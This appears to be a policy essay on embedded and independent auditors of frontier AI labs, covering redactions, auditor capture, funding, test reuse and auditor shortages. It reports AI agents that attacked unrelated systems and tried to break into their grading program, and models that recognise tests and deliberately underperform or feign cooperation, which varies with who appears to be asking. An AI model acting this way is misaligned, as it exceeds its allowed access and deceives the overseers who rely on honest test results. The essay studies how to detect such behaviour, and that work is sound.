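Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified,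 as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to match Anthropic's commitment. The terms of the agreements support this. METR may set its own priorities, but in the first phase it can do so only within one large training run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, so its work looks more like consulting than auditing.

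Apollo Research, a group that tests whether models deceive their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This restriction is serious because interviews are most useful for learning what nobody wrote down.

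Amodei now wants a law to require embedded evaluators, which *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) listed among five principles for legislation in November.

### What they can see from there

The case for embedding auditors is strongest when problems begin before a model is finished. In an incident this summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program grading them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is becoming an embedded evaluator. But the argument doesn't depend on who makes it, since a developer can use a model internally for months before release, and an auditor who arrives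 at release misses that period.

Leicht, in *send them in*, adds two practical advantages of having evaluators already in the building. They can start work on the day of an incident, whereas outsiders a developer invited to investigate got six days. They also understand the company's language, including when employees are joking. Leicht predicts that if a National Security Agency team joined a safety group's chat channel, the channel would go quiet.

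METR's work at Anthropic shows what this access can reveal. In its public August report, Anthropic stated that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. The private version added that the company had plausibly exceeded that factor, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR used the private figures to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Nobody with only the public report could have made that correction, and readers did not get it until November.

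METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. This is only weak evidence that evaluators with close access will still criticize a company, because the disagreement was mild and outsiders can't know how many criticisms evaluators withheld.

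### Friday drinks and black ink

Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, wants auditors to spend more time with employees, but he told Krywko that this also makes employees difficult to criticise. Embedded auditors get a badge and a desk and go to staff drinks on Fridays, he said, until the staff "become almost your friends". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

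Some auditors have social ties to a company's staff before they start work there. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have to step aside. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The comparison with banking is weakest here, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

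Evidence from banking also shows that two examiners applying the same rules to the same institution can reach quite different results. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues studied American banks that federal and state supervisors took turns examining, on a schedule fixed by law. Federal supervisors downgraded the same banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did. The study can't show that friendship was the reason.

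Chiodo and Edwards are also worried about redaction. Edwards made the better objection, that redactions will be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Chiodo said that a company which reserves the right to hold things back in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That goes too far, because an unredacted report could show a thief how the company's security is laid out.

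METR's first large report on Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), supports Edwards. It discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions on those grounds but conceded that they made METR's work harder to check.

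Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a description of what speeds up research would help a competitor. But a company with something to hide could give the same reason, and readers can't tell the difference. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, whereas the terms it announced for the embedded team limit redactions to certain categories. The November report therefore can't show how well those narrower terms will work.

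An audit contract can make redactions easier to judge by setting agreed categories for them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Every auditor should do the same and give the agreed category for each redaction. Someone independent also needs to read the unredacted report. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving it to the board and, in some cases, to regulators. A regulator is the better check on redactions because the board has a stake in the company's reputation.

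### Who pays, and who can end the audit

Repeated audits make a client more valuable to the auditor. Suppose the retailer's auditor charges 10,000 euros per audit, and failing the hiring tool lowers the chance of a one-year renewal from 90% to 60%. With one audit a year, the failure costs the auditor an expected 3,000 euros in next year's fees. With four audits a year, it costs 12,000, more than the fee for the audit that found the problem. Even an honest auditor who has to choose between two defensible readings of the evidence may prefer the one that keeps the client.

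Refusing a company's money makes an auditor only partly independent. METR takes no funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR received no payment for the Anthropic assessment either. But METR uses significant amounts of free access to companies' models, and it still depends on the companies to grant it access.

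METR has been unusually frank about how this affects its work. In its pilot with four developers early this year, METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. Leaving out indefensible claims is good practice, but an auditor who applies that standard only to unflattering claims will produce a report that is too favorable, even if every sentence is true.

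Leicht argues that capture is a much bigger problem while companies can choose whether to have an evaluator, and that evaluators could be more adversarial if a government required their presence. This seems right insofar as evaluators depend on companies for access. A legal requirement would do less to reduce their dependence on companies for pay if each company could still choose which evaluator to hire.

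### Comparing the remedies

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. The table compares how five remedies would apply to repeated audits.

| Remedy | How it works | What it costs or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
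| Rotation | Individual auditors leave after a fixed term | New auditors have to learn the system |
| Cooling-off period | People must wait before moving between company and auditor, in either direction | Fewer experts are available |
| Pooled funding | Companies pay into a common fund, which pays the auditors | A company can still withdraw access |
| Assigned auditors | A regulator or a lottery chooses the auditor | Someone neutral has to keep a list of qualified ones |
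| Inspection of auditors | A separate body rechecks some audits and can bar bad auditors | The inspectors need expertise and independence too |

The best evidence comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), in which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe their two-year experiment with pollution audits at 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others recheck some readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

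The experiment introduced these changes together, so it can't show how well pooled funding would work alone. Rechecking is also easier for pollution, because a second team can return to the same chimney soon after the first. An AI auditor's result may be impossible to recheck once the provider has replaced the model, which is another reason to require retained copies. Even so, no comparable evidence exists for codes of conduct or auditors' promises to be objective, so anyone designing an AI audit scheme should start with assignment, pooled pay and rechecks.

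Rechecks can be infrequent. If an inspector repeats one audit in ten, chosen at random, an auditor who skews the results of twelve audits a year has a 72% chance of having at least one rechecked. The inspector also needs the power to act on what it finds. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB, which inspects the auditors of American listed companies. The nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and a government would approve its standards.

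Auditors should rotate gradually. If two members of a six-person team leave each year, nobody stays longer than three years, and four people always remember the previous audit. Replacing the whole team at once would end more friendships between auditors and company staff, but the company would then know far more about its past audits than the new team.

The city could collect a fee from every employer that uses a hiring tool, including the retailer, and assign auditors from a list. Until it does, the retailer could sign a fixed three-year contract with its auditor and give up the right to end it because of an adverse finding. The auditor wouldn't have to worry about renewal until the third year.

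Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the September White House accord for requiring outside assessors without defining who qualifies, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from rules that demand accreditation, but the accord does leave these points out. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design controls and then evaluates them. Barr-Pulliam's work on internal auditors raised the same conflict, and a contract can forbid it.

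### Tests the company has already seen

A test can mislead even an independent auditor if the model has been trained on the questions. Most test cases stop being secret after their first use, because the provider receives every question that an auditor sends to its model. The provider could then train the next version on those questions, either deliberately or because they ended up in a large collection of user data.

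Using new cases each time solves this, but makes audits harder to compare. Suppose the retailer's auditor wants to know how much the gap between men and women has changed since March. If both audits use 2,000 pairs of CVs and all the pairs in the second are new, the margin of error on the change is about 2.0 points. If the auditor repeats the March pairs, and results for the same pair on the two dates have a correlation of 0.6, the margin shrinks to about 1.2 points. Repeating half the pairs and replacing the rest gives a margin of about 1.5 points.

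The half-and-half design seems the best compromise because it also lets auditors compare the two halves. If results improve on the repeated pairs but not on the new ones, the system has probably been adapted to the test. The retailer's first repair failed in this way.

The auditor should write all the pairs before the first audit and draw each new batch from them at random, since pairs written a year later might be harder or easier. With 12,000 pairs, the auditor could repeat the same 1,000 in every audit and add 1,000 unused ones each time. The supply would last eleven audits, or nearly three years of quarterly ones. Someone would still have to check from time to time that the old CVs look like the ones people send now.

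Embedded evaluators have to be especially careful with unused test cases. The company may be able to read tests they write on a company laptop, so they should keep unused cases on their own machines and not discuss them with the company employees they work with.

### Models that respond to the tester

New questions don't help if the model can recognise a test. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* summarises evidence from OpenAI, Apollo Research and Anthropic that frontier models can distinguish tests from real use very reliably. Some models then deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, or appear more cooperative than they are.

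A model's behaviour can also depend on who seems to be asking. In its August study, Transluce kept the tasks the same and changed only the user's apparent identity. When the user appeared to be an AI lab employee, the models answered more cautiously and reasoned at greater length and more critically. The average effects were small and are no reason to throw out existing audits, but the effects on particular tasks could be larger. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that "we don't really know how to solve it as a field".

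This may be especially a problem for embedded evaluators. An evaluator who uses a company account and internal tools looks to the model much like an AI lab employee, and so may see the model's most careful behavior. Nobody has reported testing this, but embedded teams could easily do so by sending the same tasks from inside the company and from ordinary customer accounts.

Chiodo proposes sampling the model "when it doesn't think that you're looking", which means reviewing real conversations. Steinhardt objects that such a sample "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen". Real conversations show how often a known problem affects users, and they contain no test for the model to recognise. They are less useful for finding rare failures. If a dangerous failure happens once in a million conversations, a random sample of 10,000 has only about a 1% chance of including it. To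 find that failure before it harms someone, an auditor has to construct the situation that triggers it.

An auditor should therefore both test the model and examine its real use, and compare the results where they overlap. If a model refuses a certain kind of request 99% of the time in tests but only 90% of the time in real use, the test result is not a safe basis for approval. The difference might come from how the requests are worded rather than from the model recognizing that it is being tested, but the auditor has to find out which before relying on the test.

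### Too few auditors

There aren't enough people to do all of this work. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that few outside organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely. Leicht thinks that METR is the closest to a complete embedded evaluator, that Apollo is moving towards becoming one, and that several others have too narrow a remit to do the whole job.

If each of the six companies that signed the White House accord had an embedded team as large as METR's at Anthropic, they would need 36 people in total. METR's website lists 27 technical staff, who also do research. METR and Apollo can't make up the shortfall by working with every developer, because an evaluator that did so would be hard to replace if it made a mistake, and rotating between organisations would be impossible.

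Remedies for auditor capture worsen the shortage of qualified auditors. The people best able to audit a frontier developer have often worked for one, and a two-year cooling-off period would exclude them for about as long as the field of embedded evaluation is likely to need to get started. A reasonable compromise for now would be a shorter ban with full disclosure for most people, and a long ban only for those who worked on the system being audited.

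Some of the new money for auditing comes from the companies that auditors are supposed to check. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity over five years. It also says that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. The investment could train many auditors, but Accenture also earns money by helping businesses deploy AI, so its evaluations will need the kind of rechecking that worked in Gujarat.

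Governments could hire the auditors. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private market built from scratch. But it warns that under one proposed framework, developers could release a model if the government's testers missed their deadline, so the rule would be effective only to the extent that the agency had enough staff to test on time. An understaffed regulator would struggle to keep up with releases, as an understaffed nonprofit would.

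Accounting and security firms could take on some of the work sooner. Desai points to a new service that combines an established security examination with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter. Such firms know how to check records and controls but usually need specialists to judge how a model behaves. Brundage and colleagues would let them bring in specialists through subcontracts or consortia.

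Most audits don't need a frontier specialist. The retailer needs someone who understands statistics, someone who has worked as a recruiter, and a reusable test designed by an expert. Because specialists are scarce, their time would be better spent designing such tests for others to run and rechecking a sample of the results than rerunning CVs themselves.
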